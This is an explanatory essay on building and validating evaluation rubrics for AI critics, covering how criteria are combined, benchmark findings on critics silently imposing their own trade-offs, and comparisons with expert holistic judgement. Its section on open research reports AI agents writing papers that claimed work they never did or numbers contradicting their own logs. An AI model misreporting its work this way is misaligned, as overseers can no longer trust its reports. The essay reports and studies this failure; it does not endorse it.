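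Sadler also argues that splitting a judgement into criteria isn't the reverse of building one from them. The staff found their criteria by asking what the reviewer looks for, and nothing in her answers implied that she adds up scores for them. She may use a gate without knowing it, or apply different rules to excellent and weak reports. Sadler says such habits probably explain some of the differences between holistic and analytic grades, but he doesn't measure how many.

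### Two reports and no winner

Suppose the foundation has two reports and can fund a larger trial of only one program. Report A is the tutoring report, which meets C1, C2, C3 and C5. Report B describes a trial of a spelling program. It meets C1, C3 and C4 because it answers its question, names keen volunteers as a rival explanation, and shows that both groups spelled equally well the term before. But it fails C2 and C5 because it gives no uncertainty interval and states no limitations.

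| Combination rule | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, 0.2 on each criterion | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Additive, 0.5 on C4 and 0.125 on each other criterion | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Conjunctive, all five required | fails | fails |
| Disjunctive, any one sufficient | passes | passes |
| Gate on C4 | rejected | goes through |

Both additive rows use the same verdicts, and the order of the reports depends entirely on the weights. If w₁ to w₅ are the weights of C1 to C5, A's lead over B is

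(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₅) − (w₁ + w₃ + w₄) = w₂ + w₅ − w₄

The two criteria that both reports meet don't affect the difference between their scores. A leads by 0.2 under equal weights and trails by 0.25 under the second set of weights. If C4 has more than a third of the total weight and the other four criteria share the rest equally, B wins.

The rubric lists five properties that are good to have, but it doesn't specify whether an interval and a list of limitations together count for more than a test of the main rival. A critic therefore can't choose between the two reports from the criteria alone. The reviewer's own remark would settle the choice, since she rejected A for exactly the fault that B avoids, but her remark isn't in the rubric.

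A heavily weighted criterion can also work as a gate if the pass mark is high enough. If C4 has a weight of 0.5, a report that fails only C4 scores 0.5, so any pass mark above 0.5 makes C4 compulsory. The staff should therefore choose the weights and the pass mark together.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) offer a general test for cases like this in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. They say a verdict has "specification support" only if every weighting the rubric allows picks the same winner. The test is to find the smallest and largest values of one option's lead over the other under the allowed weightings. If both are positive or both are negative, the rubric supports a winner. If a rubric allows any positive weights, the lead between A and B can range from almost −1, with nearly all the weight on C4, to almost +1, with nearly all of it on C2 and C5, so the rubric supports no winner.

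Some pairs of reports can be ranked without choosing weights. A report that met all five criteria would beat both A and B under any positive weights, because it would do at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. For the other pairs, someone has to add a premise. If the staff declare that C4 outweighs C2 and C5 together, B beats A under any weights consistent with that premise. Pan and colleagues call this "explicit completion". If a critic names a winner without stating the premise that its choice needs, they call it "silent value completion". The term describes only the critic's output, not its intentions.

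### What critics do with an undecided pair

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to find out how often critics do this. Its tasks are simple, such as saying whether 66 or 11 is larger, and each answer either meets or fails five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In the main test, the critics saw only a list showing which answer was ahead on each criterion, or that the two were level. They didn't see the answers themselves, so misreading an answer couldn't explain their mistakes.

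The instructions told each critic to name a winner only if one answer was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. If each answer was ahead on a criterion, the critic should reply that the pair was underdetermined. The instructions forbade weights, priorities and majority voting.

Six open-weight models, answering without a reasoning step, judged every pair correctly when one answer was ahead on every criterion or the two were tied. On the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, they named winners that the rule did not support, at rates from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

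The researchers then swapped the two answers and asked again. In 577 cases a model chose the same answer both times, and it was always the one ahead on more criteria. In these cases the models had used the majority rule that the instructions banned. They make up about a quarter of the 2,233 unsupported winners in the original order. The rest changed or disappeared after the swap, so many of them depended on which answer came first.

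Reasoning before answering nearly eliminated the errors. Three models that reasoned first judged every possible pattern of five comparisons, in several formats, and named an unsupported winner in 2 of 9,720 conflict judgements. In one case the model overlooked an entry, and in the other it identified a four-to-one split between the criteria but still chose the option favoured by four.

A harder test used the answers themselves and a stronger reasoning model, GPT-6.1-sol, which judged 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for a total of 400 judgements. When the prompt included the rule, the model named no winners. In another version, the model was told to compare the answers on each criterion and give an overall assessment, but not how to trade the criteria off. It could still reply that the pair was underdetermined, and did so 220 times, but it named a winner 176 times. In 119 of those 176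 judgements (29.8% of all 400), it gave no premise that would justify the choice.

How often it named a winner depended on how uneven the conflict was. It named one 5.4% of the time when each answer was ahead on one criterion, 66.0% when the split was two to one, and 95.8% when it was four to one. Whenever it named a winner in an uneven split, it picked the answer ahead on more criteria. Reports A and B split two to one, since A is ahead on C2 and C5 and B only on C4. A critic that behaved the same way would usually pick A, the report that the reviewer rejected.

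The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the missing rule may not explain the whole change. The tasks are artificial, and the researchers selected the conflicts, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Asking for an overall assessment also arguably invites the critic to use its own judgement, and human reviewers seldom state their weights either. But the foundation wants its reviewer's trade-off, and if the critic substitutes another without saying so, the staff can't notice or correct it.

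### Why better reasoning doesn't supply the trade-off

Reasoning helped when the prompt contained a rule that the model could follow more carefully. Reasoning can't decide between A and B, because the answer depends on whether w₄ is larger than w₂ + w₅, and nobody has specified which is larger. A perfect reasoner would report that it doesn't know the winner.

A model that has read many funders' guidelines could guess that funders care more about a tested rival than about a list of limitations. It might be right, but the guess would be based on what other funders want. If the staff also gave it the reviewer's past decisions, it could try to infer her trade-off from them, but it would then be relying on information that isn't in the rubric.

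People who agree on every criterion don't always prefer the same answer overall. Pan and colleagues studied MultiPref, a set of human comparisons in which four people judge each pair of model answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also say which answer they prefer overall. In 23 of the pairs they studied, all four people agreed on which answer was ahead on each criterion, and each answer was ahead on at least one. In seven of the 23, people preferred different answers overall. In four of those seven, the people who disagreed had given the same scores on all three criteria, so their disagreement must come from how they combined the scores or from something the criteria left out.

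### Tests on human scores

A rubric can support a verdict that its reviewer would reject. To measure how often this happens, Pan and colleagues applied their rule to human scores instead of an AI critic's. In MultiPref, they predicted each person's overall preference from that person's criterion scores, but only when one answer scored higher on at least one criterion and lower on none. They then repeated the predictions using the other three people's average criterion scores.

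On the 2,707 preferences that both versions predicted, the person's own scores gave the wrong answer 16 times (0.6%), while other people's averaged scores did so 780 times (28.8%). Averaging doesn't explain the gap, because a single other person's scores did about as badly, with 29.9% errors on a somewhat smaller set. Every version used the same rule, so the difference came from whose criterion verdicts went into it.

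The 0.6% figure probably makes the result look better than it is, because the same person gave both the criterion scores and the overall preference, and Sadler observed that markers adjust their scores to fit their overall preference. Even so, the difference between the two figures is large enough that the foundation should worry about the verdicts as much as the weights. If the reviewer thinks report B tested its main rival and the critic thinks it didn't, no combination rule will recover her decision.

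AI critics had the same difficulty with these answers. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol the 23 pairs on which all four people saw a conflict, along with the rule that forbids naming a winner in such cases. It named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements, and three other reasoning models did so more often. Every winner followed correctly from the critic's own criterion verdicts, so the critics had applied the rule but had not identified the conflicts that the people saw.

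Declaring a trade-off let the rule decide more comparisons in HUMAINE, another human dataset. People compared two models on task performance, communication, smoothness of interaction, and trust and safety, and then named an overall winner. Without any trade-offs, the rule decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. The researchers then declared that each criterion must weigh between 0.20 and 0.40. Any three criteria together then weigh at least 0.60, so they always outweigh the fourth. This decided another 756 comparisons, raising the total to 80.5%.

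Among the added decisions, 3.9% went against the person's overall choice, compared with 0.9% of those that needed no trade-off. That is still low, so people in this dataset usually sided with three criteria against one. The researchers also tried a more cautious declaration that let the trust and safety criterion weigh up to 0.55. Safety could then outweigh the other three, so the rule gave no verdict when safety alone was on the other side. With this declaration, the rule decided 518 of the 756 comparisons and made 14 fewer errors.

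The foundation could infer weights from choices instead of declaring them. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 people in MultiPref, using up to four of each person's earlier choices between answers whose criteria conflicted. They kept only the weightings that would have produced those choices and applied them to later comparisons. This added 110 decisions, but of the 106 they could check against a clear preference, 16 (about 15%) were wrong. For two people, no set of weights fitted their few choices. They may not have been adding up weighted criteria at all, as Sadler suspects, or they may have made a mistake. Four choices from the foundation's reviewer would narrow the range of weights she might be using, but the staff couldn't rely on the result without checking it on further reports.

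### The case for formulas

A large body of research on prediction suggests that an expert would do badly at combining the verdicts in her head, even though Sadler's objections make that approach appealing. The research began with the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed studies comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, call his distinction between gathering information and combining it crucial. A critic gathers information when it decides whether a report meets C4, and Meehl's question was who or what should then combine that information.

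Formulas have generally done better than human judgement. Grove and Meehl (1996) considered 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found the formula almost always at least as accurate. In a meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues put the average advantage at about 10%. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the others, the difference was small or favoured the experts. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, spanning 56 years, and again found formulas somewhat more accurate. Formulas also take almost no effort to apply.

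The weights need not be good. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) tried to predict how professors would later rate 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, using each student's admission test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity. Weights fitted to part of the data gave predictions that correlated .38 with the professors' ratings in the rest. Equal weights gave a correlation of .48, while the admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the professors' ratings.

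The committee's figure comes from 23 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year. All the students had also been admitted, which would tend to lower the correlations, probably most of all for the committee that had selected them. So the comparison makes the committee look worse than it was, but the result for equal weights doesn't depend on that comparison.

Dawes's explanation is that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. He describes a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, in which expert doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. The ratings barely correlated with how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

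A formula can even outperform the expert it imitates. Researchers fit the formula's weights to a judge's past predictions, then use it in the judge's place. When 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell neurosis from psychosis using personality test profiles, such formulas beat 26 of them. Dawes attributes this to consistency, because the formula applies the judge's general policy without the day-to-day variation. This is a reason for the foundation to estimate the reviewer's weights even if she doesn't consciously use any.

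Dawes's argument for sums applies when more of each property predicts a better outcome, whatever the values of the others. Test scores and grades probably meet this condition. An uncertainty interval doesn't if it improves reports that tested their main rival but makes other reports more misleading. Dawes's argument is therefore compatible with Sadler's point about interactions, since sums should work well where interactions are weak and badly where one property determines whether another helps or harms.

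Dawes's result also doesn't show that equal weights are right for A and B. It concerns accuracy over many cases, where mistakes on a few close pairs make little difference. And a prediction formula is judged by how well it predicts something, so the foundation would first have to say what its scores should predict.

### Where there is an outcome to predict

Sadler accepts that formulas have matched or beaten experts in some settings, and that equal or even random weights have sometimes done nearly as well as fitted ones. His main reply is that little of this research carries over to grading. Marks on qualitative criteria don't behave like physical measurements, and no accepted principle or evidence guides the choice of criteria and weights. Above all, no independent result can later show that an essay's grade was wrong, as a scan or laboratory test can for a doctor's diagnosis.

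Teachers could fit the weights to experts' holistic grades. Sadler objects that teachers couldn't then tell students the weights in advance, and that analytic grading would rest on the holistic judgement it was supposed to replace. The first objection doesn't apply to the foundation, which hasn't promised anyone a fixed set of weights. The second matters less for the foundation than for a university, because the foundation wants to reproduce its reviewer's decisions. But fitting a formula to her decisions wouldn't show whether they are right.

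Dawes argues for using formulas even when the outcome can't be measured in time. Admissions committees, for example, would like to predict how fulfilled a student's whole career will be. In his view, they still know roughly which qualities matter and in which direction, and can add those up instead of relying on intuition. This supports addition as a sensible default, but it doesn't help with A and B, because both sides already agree that intervals, limitations and tests are all good.

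Some AI evaluations can be checked against an independent outcome. Programming and mathematics have tests and known solutions, which developers already use, and forecasts can be compared with what happens later. In these fields, developers can choose the criteria weights that make the total score best predict the outcome, as Meehl and Dawes would recommend. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per predictor to beat equal weights, so a rubric with five criteria would need 75 to 100 works with known outcomes.

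Tact in a reply to a grieving user and clarity in a summary have no such outcome. Developers can ask which reply people prefer, but a preference is another judgement of the work rather than an outcome. For many tasks, an outcome covers only part of the standard. Tests can show that a program runs correctly, but not that other programmers will be able to maintain it.

Trial reports fall in between, because the foundation sometimes pays for a larger trial of the same program. If the gain reappears, the first report's conclusion was probably true. The staff could check whether conclusions hold up more often when the first report met C4, and by how much. One larger trial wouldn't settle whether the reviewer was right about one report, because she objects to conclusions that go beyond their evidence, and such a conclusion can still be true. Over many trials, though, well-supported conclusions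 should hold up more often.

These outcomes will be biased if the foundation pays for larger trials only after reports that pass. It will never learn what happened to the programs it turned down, so it can't tell whether C4 wrongly excluded good ones. To find out, it could fund a few of the rejected programs, chosen at random.

Until it has such data, the foundation has to get its rule from the reviewer. The staff show her reports A and B, and she prefers B. They ask whether any number of other merits would make up for the missing test in A, and she says no. The test therefore has to be a gate, because enough other merits could offset even a large weight. She has no strong view about the remaining criteria, so the staff weight them equally when comparing the reports that pass the gate.

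The gate makes the decision depend on the verdict that the critic is most likely to get wrong. If the critic judges C4 correctly only two thirds of the time, as the staff's rough calculation suggested, the gate could reject about one in three of the reports that meet C4. With equal weights, each of those mistakes would have lowered a report's score by only 0.2, but the tutoring report would also have been approved. The staff keep the gate and have a person check any report that fails C4 before rejecting it.

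## Testing the rubric against judgement of the whole work

The foundation's staff chose their gate after showing the reviewer only two reports. A report passes only if it meets C4, which requires the result of a test that could have favoured the most threatening rival explanation. The staff don't know how often this rule would match her decisions on other reports. To find out, they have to compare the rubric's results with the verdicts she reaches by reading whole reports.

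### Setting up the comparison

The staff first pick a hundred reports at random from those the foundation has received. They exclude any that were used to write the criteria, choose the gate or draft the critic's instructions, since a rubric will usually fit the reports it came from.

1. The reviewer accepts or rejects each report as a whole and gives her reason in a sentence. An experienced colleague does the same independently. Neither looks at the criteria or the critic's output.
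2. The staff measure how often the two people agree, and how often the reviewer agrees with herself when she judges a report twice.
3. The critic applies the rubric. The staff fix the model, the instructions and the combination rule beforehand.
4. The staff compare the rubric's decisions with the reviewer's.
5. They read the reports on which the two differ.

The experts have to give their verdicts before they read the rubric, because people who have just read a list of criteria tend to look for what is on it. The reviewer helped to write the rubric, so the staff use decisions she made before it existed. Her standard may have changed since then, so they also ask her to judge some of the old reports again.

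The second step shows how much agreement the staff can hope for. Suppose the reviewer reverses one decision in ten on a second reading. If her slips are random, she makes about one in every twenty decisions on each reading, so a rubric that captured her standard perfectly would still differ from about 5% of her verdicts. The staff can also compare the rubric's rate of agreement with her to the colleague's, although a rubric that agrees with her as often as the colleague does may go wrong on different reports and for worse reasons.

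Once the staff change the rubric because of a report, they can no longer use that report to test it. They should keep a second batch of reports unread to test the revised version.

### What an agreement figure can hide

Suppose the test gives the results below, where the rubric "accepts" any report that gets through the gate on C4.

| Constructed results | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
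|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric accepts | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Rubric rejects | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The two agree on 30 + 45 reports, so agreement is 0.75. To calculate Cohen's kappa, the staff need the agreement they would expect by chance. The rubric accepts half of the reports and the reviewer accepts 35%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would accept 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.175 of the reports and both would reject 0.50 × 0.65 = 0.325, which makes 0.50 in total. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the rubric covers:

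κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

A kappa of 0.50 is similar to many of the figures for critics and experts on single criteria. Yet the reviewer rejects 20 of the 50 reports that the rubric accepts, so if the foundation acted on the rubric alone, she would have rejected 40% of the reports it approved.

Neither agreement nor kappa shows whether the rubric mostly accepts reports the reviewer would reject or rejects reports she would accept. If the 20 and the 5 were swapped, agreement would still be 0.75 and kappa would still be 0.50. The reviewer would then reject only 5 of the 35 reports that the rubric accepted, but the rubric would reject 20 of the 50 that she wanted. A foundation that pays for an expensive trial after each approval would prefer this second rubric, while one that is afraid of missing a good program would prefer the original.

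In the table, only 5 of the 50 rejections are wrong, compared with 20 of the 50 acceptances. The staff had planned to have a person check every report that fails C4, but on these figures the checker's time would be better spent on the reports that pass.

The 40% holds only for a similar mix of good and bad reports. In this sample, the rubric accepts 30 of the 35 reports that meet the reviewer's standard (86%) and 20 of the 65 that don't (31%). Suppose these rates stay the same, but next year only one report in ten meets her standard. Out of 1,000 reports, the rubric would accept about 86 of the 100 good ones and 277 of the 900 others, and she would reject 76% of what it accepted. A test on equal numbers of good and bad reports would therefore give a misleading figure unless the staff corrected for the mix. Because this sample has only 50 acceptances, the true share of accepted reports that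 she would reject could also plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 55%.

### Excellent work that fails and poor work that passes

To test whether a set of criteria is sufficient, Sadler suggests that assessors look for work they consider excellent but that fails some of the criteria, and work they consider poor but that meets them. In the table, these are the 5 reports that pass only the reviewer's judgement and the 20 that pass only the rubric. One clear example of either kind shows that the rubric is faulty, but no amount of agreement can prove that the criteria are complete.

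The staff already have an example of the first kind. When they replaced the tutoring report's conclusion with "pupils who used the program scored higher on one test at these two schools", the reviewer accepted it. That version contains no test of a rival explanation, so it fails C4 and the gate rejects it. But it doesn't need one, because it no longer claims that the program caused the higher scores.

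Among the 20, they find a report on a maths program at two schools. It shows that both groups had the same marks the term before, which is a fair test of whether keen pupils explain the gain. It also gives an interval and states its limitations, so it meets all five criteria. But it concludes that the program would raise marks in every secondary school in the country, and the reviewer rejects it with the same remark she made about the tutoring report.

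Both faults have the same cause. Her remark was about the gap between the evidence and the conclusion, but C4 is only about the evidence. The staff had a candidate criterion about which schools the conclusion covers, but lost it when they merged their candidates into more general ones. They can restore it, and apply C4 only to reports that claim the program caused the result. They then need to test the new version on the unread batch to see whether it does better.

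Other disagreements may come from the critic rather than the rubric. To find out which, a member of staff applies the criteria by hand to each disputed report. If his verdicts lead to the reviewer's decision, the critic misapplied a sound criterion, perhaps by counting a survey of pupils' enjoyment as a test of keenness. If his verdicts match the critic's, the criteria or the combination rule must change. This is worth checking early, because in the MultiPref audit the choice of whose criterion verdicts to use made a large difference under the same rule.

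Some disagreements should change the reviewer's verdict rather than the rubric. She might, for instance, have accepted a weak report because she admired the team that wrote it (a halo effect). Sadler's test treats her overall verdict as correct, so the staff show her the critic's reasons for each disputed report and ask whether she stands by her verdict. They also keep a record of her original verdicts, because using only the revised ones would overstate how well the rubric matched her judgement.

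A random sample may contain few extreme cases, so the staff should also search for them. They can ask her to pick the worst of the twenty highest-scoring reports, and run the rubric on the best reports she remembers. These searches are good at finding faults but can't show how common they are.

### What human markers reward

Studies of human marking have not settled whether analytic or holistic judgement is better. According to *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019), the main reviews of rubric research (Jönsson and Svingby, Reddy and Andrade, and Brookhart) conclude that neither kind of rubric is better for reliability, validity or learning. Some studies find that markers agree with each other more when they mark holistically, and others find the opposite. Individual markers seem to be more consistent when they use a rubric, though fewer researchers have studied this.

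Reliability means that the same work gets the same verdict from different markers or on different days. Validity means that the verdict depends on the qualities it is supposed to depend on. The reviews found much less research on validity than on reliability, and much of the validity research concerned linguistic features of the writing or what users thought of the rubrics.

The 2019 study looks at one part of validity, using 3,436 exam essays from a science department at a British university. Before marking began, a team of three lecturers wrote down how much each of seven criteria should count. Markers then gave each essay a holistic percentage mark, as they always had, and recorded a level from "fail" to "excellent" on each criterion. The researchers fitted a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict the holistic mark from the seven levels. They took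 each criterion's contribution to the predictions as its real weight.

| Group of criteria | Expected, year 2 | From the marks, year 2 | Expected, year 3 | From the marks, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking | 50% | 32% | 60% | 31% |
| Knowledge and understanding | 45% | 51% | 35% | 52% |
| Writing and citation | 5% | 17% | 5% | 17% |

Knowledge counted most in the marks in both the second and third years, and the weights hardly changed between the years. The team had expected critical thinking to count most, and to count more in the third year than in the second. Sentence structure and scientific language, which the team had weighted at zero, together made up 9% of the weight.

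These figures are less exact than they look. A criterion on which nearly every student does equally well can't help predict the marks, even if markers care a lot about it. Several criteria were also strongly correlated, so the model could use one in place of another. The same person gave both the overall mark and the criterion levels, so the study can't show whether separate analytic and holistic markers would agree. The change in ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages because it was nearly always the same when the researchers reran the model.

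If the ranking is right, the department's lecturers professed one standard and practised another. The department later replaced holistic marking with a formula, which markers trusted because it drew on the weights found in their own marks. The formula therefore preserves their practice, including the part that the design team might have wanted to correct. The foundation faces the same choice between professed and practised standards. Matching the reviewer's past decisions will reproduce her habits, and she may not approve of all of them once she sees them written down.

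### Blind comparisons of AI work

GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, compares whole pieces of professional work without a rubric. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations, such as lawyers and nurses, supplied tasks based on their own jobs. Other experts in the same occupation then chose the better of two pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional, without being told which was which. OpenAI also trained an automated grader to predict these preferences. The grader agreed with the experts about 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time.

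The grader agrees with the experts almost as often as they agree with each other, but agreement among the experts is low, and similar rates can hide different kinds of error. The experts may differ because of random slips, while the grader may consistently prefer neater formatting. An agreement rate can't distinguish between the two, so someone has to read the disagreements here as well.

*Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company ByteDance, takes the opposite approach. It scores 1,346 professional tasks with rubrics, most of which contain 15 to 40 weighted items. Models drafted the items, and experts developed and reviewed them. The team removed tasks that depended on subjective preference and kept those with clearly definable success criteria. This makes the scores easier to reproduce, but it excludes the tasks on which a rubric and an expert's overall judgement would be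 most likely to disagree. Even on the remaining tasks, a law firm can't tell from the leading models' average of about 55% whether a partner would send a model's memo to a client. The firm would have to ask partners whether they would send each memo as a whole, then find the score above which they usually say yes.

Researchers at Meta found a case in which criteria seem to have made a critic's judgement worse. They removed one section, such as the introduction or the conclusion, from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement. Then they asked AI critics which version was better. Li, Jin and colleagues report in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) that the critics preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), an account of Meta's earlier blog post on the work, the figure depended on which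 of two models, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6, did the writing and which did the judging. The critics saw each pair in both orders, and the replacements had to be within about 15% of the original's length, so neither position nor length can explain much of the preference.

When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task and a critic scored the sections with it, the model's section won every time. Meta attributes this to the rubrics, which tended to reward breadth and fluent prose and to penalise deliberate omissions by the human authors. An author may leave a result out of an introduction because readers don't need it yet, but a critic using a list of desirable contents marks the result as missing and gives a higher score to a section that covers everything.

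Meta then revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the human sections scored higher. On five papers held back from the revision, the average gap between human and model scores rose from −4.2 to +2.76 over seven rounds, becoming positive in the fourth. This shows that the revisions didn't merely fit the papers that prompted them. But the method assumes that the published section is always better. If a model sometimes writes a clearer abstract than the published one, a rubric revised in this way will come to penalise it. The rubric might also reward signs of human authorship that have little to do with quality.

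The project's human judgements don't test this assumption, because all 38 that Novaknown counts compare one model's writing with another's. In 18, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers and preferred a model trained on the new rubrics to the untrained version 16 times. In the other 20, readers compared stories and preferred the trained model 19 times. None of these judgements shows how often experts would choose the original section over an AI replacement, so the 63.5% to 84.6% range measures how often critics departed from the published text, and only indirectly how often they departed from expert opinion. GDPval's design would supply the missing comparison if researchers who hadn't seen the paper read both sections without knowing their source.

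### Reviewing research

Scientific papers are a hard case for rubrics because reviewers have to judge work that nobody has done before. The review form for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks for a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, and whether they have dealt with the paper's limitations. Reviewers score quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then the whole paper from 1 to 6 and their own confidence from 1 to 5. The form therefore records both an analytic judgement, in the four separate scores, and a holistic one, in the overall score. No formula connects the two, so reviewers decide for themselves how to combine the four scores.

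Human reviewers using such forms often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review some of the same papers. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees made different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. These rounded figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, so chance agreement would be 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625, and kappa would be (0.75 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.33. The committees agreed as often as the foundation's rubric and reviewer did in the constructed table, but their kappa was lower because two committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance.

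An AI reviewer that matched one committee's decisions 75% of the time would therefore do as well as another committee. That is a weak reason to use it if the decisions are partly arbitrary. The political scientist Gary King and his colleague Steven Worthington compared reviews instead of decisions, and claim that language models outperform human reviewers. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, reports that both people and AI systems judged the reviews, and that the AI reviews were rated better on basically every measure. He still thinks King and Worthington's paper fails to support its headline claim. A review can be thorough, specific and polite and still recommend the wrong decision, so a preference for AI reviews wouldn't by itself show that journals could rely on them to choose papers.

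Musgrave also raises a political objection to AI reviewers. Their prompts contain some view of what good political science is, so journals that adopted them might entrench whichever view was dominant at the time. The foundation faces a smaller version of this risk, because a rubric passes a test against the reviewer's past decisions by matching what she used to think. If researchers in her field later change their minds about small trials, the rubric won't change unless someone repeats the test.

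### Rubrics for research without a known answer

Rubrics work best for research when the result already exists. PaperBench, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, tests whether AI agents can reproduce 20 published machine-learning papers. The developers wrote a rubric for each paper with the help of one of its authors, breaking the work into smaller and smaller parts until each could be marked pass or fail. The rubrics together contain 8,316 such items, and weighted averages combine the results into a single score. An author can write these items because the paper already shows which experiments mattered and roughly how they came out. The developers tested AI critics by comparing their verdicts on individual items with human verdicts. This comparison doesn't show whether the total score would rank whole reproductions as an author would.

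In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to write rubrics for questions nobody had answered. Ten scientists, most of them connected with American national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and stated the conditions a successful study would have to meet. A model turned these into rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to the rubrics and task instructions. Nine AI agents, which could see the conditions, then attempted all 15 studies.

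None of the 135 papers met every condition. An AI critic found that 114 failed on integrity, most often because they reported work that the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. Criteria are well suited to catching these failures, because a critic with access to the code and logs can check a number against its source. Human reviewers who see only the finished paper would probably miss many of these failures. The critic, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents and had the best integrity record, with 11 of its 15 papers passing. It may have done better work or judged its own work leniently.

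The conditions are necessary, so a paper that truly fails one falls short of what the scientist asked for. But we can't apply the second half of Sadler's test to a rubric that rejects everything, because there is no accepted work to examine. A low score can also have causes other than a bad paper. In a different part of their project, Meta's researchers had an agent build benchmarks, and they warn that a broken task, an impossible requirement or a faulty grader would all produce low scores. To guard against this, they make the agent supply a reference solution, which has to score at least 0.9 before any other model attempts the task. For open research, the nearest equivalent would be a good follow-up study by the scientists themselves. If the critic rejected that too, the rubric or the critic would probably be at fault.

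### Which objections a criterion could have caught

Kirgis and colleagues went back to asking experts for overall verdicts. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS in 2026 but were not yet public. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to write a paper, with $3,000 for its own model use and separate credits for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper using a conference review form.

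One question was whether developers could control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its internal weights. David Africa gave the agent's paper 2 out of 6, a rejection. The other question was how to tell whether a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Viet Nguyen gave that paper 1, the lowest score. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have favoured their own approach. But both were confident in their verdicts, and their objections are specific enough to compare with possible criteria.

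During the work, the agents could also ask another AI model to review their drafts using the conference's review form, so its comments can be compared with those of the human reviewers.

| Human reviewer's objection | Could a criterion written in advance catch it? | AI reviewer's final comment |
|---|---|---|
| A few signals inside the model failed, and the paper concludes that none can work | Yes: a negative conclusion covers only what the authors tried | Six failed measures don't establish the claim |
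| The paper measures a trait by counting words typical of it, after training on text full of such words | Yes: the measure could have shown that the method failed | Asks whether the word list measures the trait at all |
| The authors seem to have picked the traits by hand | Yes: the paper justifies its selection | Calls them the friendliest possible case |
| The proposed detection method repeats earlier work | Partly: the critic has to know the earlier work | Calls the method off-the-shelf |
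| The writing hides what the authors did and found | Partly: the critic has to know what matters | Complains of a long block of hedging |
| It is unclear what the personality method is useful for | Hardly: this depends on what the field needs | Says the paper offers only a measurement |

Like the foundation reviewer's remark, the first objection is that the conclusion went beyond the evidence, though in a different field. General criteria could cover about half of the objections in the table, and an AI reviewer with a conference review form and no special list of things to check raised some version of all six. It missed less than one might expect, given how bad the papers were.

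The AI reviewer differed from the human reviewers in how much importance it gave the objections. Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviews listed the most damaging points among many minor ones, and that the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. The AI reviewer usually recommended a "weak reject" where the humans rejected the work outright. A longer list of criteria wouldn't fix this and might make it worse by adding more minor points. The reviewers would have to say which single objections are enough to reject a paper, as the foundation's reviewer did when she made C4 a gate.

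Nguyen's review also shows that a statement of limitations can be worth little. He praised the paper for stating its limitations thoroughly, and sometimes excessively, but gave it the lowest score. The paper would easily have met the foundation's C5.

Africa added a comment that he said he would leave out of a real review. He wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's work, which was to map personality traits so that developers could use the map when training new personas. A rubric could include this as a criterion, but only someone who had done the research would know to write it. It is also the comment that could most easily be called biased, because a different answer to the same question might be just as good.

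It is easy to find a criterion that fits an objection after reading it, so the table probably makes the criteria look better than they are. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision, but this is weak evidence of sound judgement, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record. Only two papers went to the experts in the main study, and both were bad. Kirgis and colleagues say that they can't tell whether the AI reviews reflected quality. One of the outside reviewing tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

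A fairer test would also use the human teams' own papers. The authors would write their criteria and mark those that should act as gates before seeing the agent's paper. The critic would then score both papers without knowing who wrote them, and other specialists would judge each paper as a whole. If the specialists clearly preferred the human paper but the critic scored the two alike, comparing the specialists' reasons with the criteria would show where to look for the fault.

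## What happens when a model is trained against the rubric

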